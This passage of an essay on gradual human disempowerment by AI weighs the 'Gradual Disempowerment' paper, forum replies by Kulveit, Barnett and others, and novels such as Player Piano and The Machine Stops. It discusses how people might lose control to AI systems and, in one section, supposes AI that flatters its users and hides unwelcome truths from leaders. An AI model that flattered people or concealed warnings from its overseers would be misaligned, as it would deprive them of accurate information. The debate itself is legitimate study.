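He is surely right that a smooth slide is unlikely. But his history is better evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed, and a suppressed revolt can even strengthen the people it was aimed at. He concedes that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived.

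Duvenaud goes further and suggests that resistance could speed up the process. Governments can tolerate protests today partly because most people have to be at work. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, and AI to help them organise, he thinks a state would restrict their freedoms or collapse. It would also have one less reason to let people move about freely, since they would have no jobs to get to. This is plausible for a state with robot police. A state that still relies on human officers would have to ask them to suppress their own unemployed relatives, and they might refuse.

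Of the six works, only *Player Piano* takes Jedlička's subject seriously. In the novel, people start rebuilding the machines before the authorities have retaken the city, a complication Jedlička does not consider.

### Whether aligned AI would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, objects that if AI systems do what their owners want, the systems' income belongs to those owners, who are people. Even if some AIs earned wages, competition from copies could drive those wages down, and governments could tax them. Wealth might become extremely concentrated, but people would still own it.

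The objection is strongest against the idea that everyone loses power. A few dozen people lead the main countries and AI companies. If their AI is aligned, they can ask it whether they are about to lose control, and it will tell them. According to the notes, it is hard to see why they would then let it happen. The notes include a guess that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

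Kulveit replied in the comments that a government's AI would serve the government as an institution, whose interests differ from those of any person in it. Making it serve the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would fight that. He also doubts that formal ownership is enough. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it.

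Another commenter thought the royal example supported the other side. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was overthrown before British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully. If monarchs are the model, the loss of power may involve a good deal of open conflict, much as Jedlička expects.

The notes also include an attempt at the best case for the theory. Suppose customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths about where society is heading. The companies' leaders might come to believe the flattering version too, so nobody with power hears the warning. The notes call this more convincing than expected but still not very likely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check what it says.

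This dispute closely resembles the difference between *Manna* and *The Machine Stops*. In Brain's America an elite stays in charge, as the notes predict. In Forster's world the committees announce decisions, but nobody knows where they come from, which is much closer to Kulveit's picture. On present evidence Brain's version seems easier to reach, because powerful people would not have to overlook their own interests for decades. People can bargain with an elite, shame it or overthrow it, whereas they would have to redesign an arrangement that nobody directs, though a resident of the dormitories might see little difference between the two.

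According to the notes, a slow process also leaves time to respond, so most of the work can wait until the problem is clearer. Forster's story suggests why waiting may be a mistake. Vashti has months of warning and complains promptly, but the committee that receives her complaint can no longer do anything about it.

### Whether a peaceful loss of power is bad

Replying to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett argued that people could lose relative power without becoming worse off. The aristocracy declined during the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily suffer, and most other people gained. Barnett argued that people could similarly benefit from trade with AIs that have different goals, and the AIs could benefit too. People would live off their land, businesses and investments, as retired people do now, and laws would protect them. He added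 that AIs may themselves have interests that deserve respect, and compared them to children, whom parents allow to grow up and pursue their own aims.

Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats to argue the opposite. They owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but as he understands it they still ended up slightly poorer. An earl who ran out of money could at least take a job, which people may not be able to do in future.

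Ian Turner, another commenter, asked what would happen if AIs invested better than people. Suppose people own 90 of the world's 100 units of wealth, and machines, or companies that no person controls, own the other 10. People's wealth grows by 5% a year and the machines' by 15%.

| Years | People's wealth | Machines' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 30 | 389 | 662 | 37% |
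| 50 | 1,032 | 10,837 | 9% |

After fifty years people are more than eleven times richer but own less than a tenth of all wealth. Barnett could fairly call this a good result. But total wealth has grown about 119-fold, and if land prices have risen as fast, people's wealth will buy only about a tenth as much land as it did at the start. A falling share of wealth can therefore become an absolute loss when people want to buy things whose supply is fixed. People who already owned land would be safe as long as the law kept protecting them.

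Barnett expected that it would. He argued that every individual today is helpless against everyone else combined but does not live in fear, because laws protect the weak. Turner was not persuaded and asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their forests. People who enforce laws for the weak might need the same protection later. The whole case depends on whether machines would have a similar reason to maintain laws for people. The example also assumes that machines can own wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this assumption, and a legislature could forbid such ownership.

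Duvenaud thinks nobody has to choose between the interests of people and those of AIs. People who stay in control can still create a civilisation of machines if they decide that one would be wonderful. If they lose control first, competition will determine what kind of civilisation follows, and it may favour beings that merely grow. Someone who thinks that AIs' interests count as much as people's could still ask why people alone should decide whether to create a civilisation of machines.

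### Stories as evidence and as sources of hypotheses

People kept citing *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* in reply to the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he objected that a film can't serve as an example, because its events did not happen and the writer picked them to entertain. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%, but a novelist has to choose one and describe it in detail. Yudkowsky caught himself reasoning from fiction too, when he defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel by arguing that the man had lost most of his equipment.

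The warning applies to everything in the table above. The revolt against automation in Ilium failed because Vonnegut decided that it should, so it isn't evidence that real revolts would fail. Agreement between the stories adds little evidence, because they resemble one another partly through selection, since anyone collecting stories about obedient machines leaves out the rest, and partly through borrowing. Vonnegut took his plot from *Brave New World*, and Pohl got his premise from his editor.

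Detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a plot needs ten independent events, each 80% likely, all ten will happen only about 11% of the time. *Manna* needs cheap robot vision, mass unemployment, captured elections and much else. The same arithmetic should concern the theorists too. Six independent claims, each 80% likely, would all be true about 26% of the time. The claims in *Gradual Disempowerment* support one another, so if each is 80% likely, the chance that all are true is higher than 26%.

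Yudkowsky's deeper worry is that stories determine which possibilities people consider. Most of the work in forecasting is finding the few possibilities that deserve attention, and someone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped that work. Familiar films about machine revolt may have narrowed discussions of AI in this way. A reader who knew only Vonnegut could make a different mistake by asking whether the unemployed will be given make-work repairing roads, but not whether they will have anything to eat.

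Few philosophers deny that fiction can teach people about the real world, partly because, according to an essay at Aesthetics for Birds, novels make claims about that world. In *Player Piano*, for example, engineers record machinists' movements, as General Electric really did. But the novel also describes a third world war, so readers need outside sources, such as David Noble's work, to tell which events really happened.

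A story can give readers a hypothesis that had not occurred to them, even if the story isn't true. *Learning from counterfactuals* credits the writer Wei Dai with this idea, called "fictional insight". The hypothesis then has to be tested against evidence from outside the story. Forster's story suggests that people lose a skill when a machine exercises it for them, and researchers could look for that loss among doctors. Vonnegut's suggests that people want work as well as money, which the trial in the refugee camps could have contradicted.

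The scene at the Orange-O machine also implies that people who smash machines in anger will soon rebuild them because they enjoy the work. A historian could check this in the towns where the Luddites were active.
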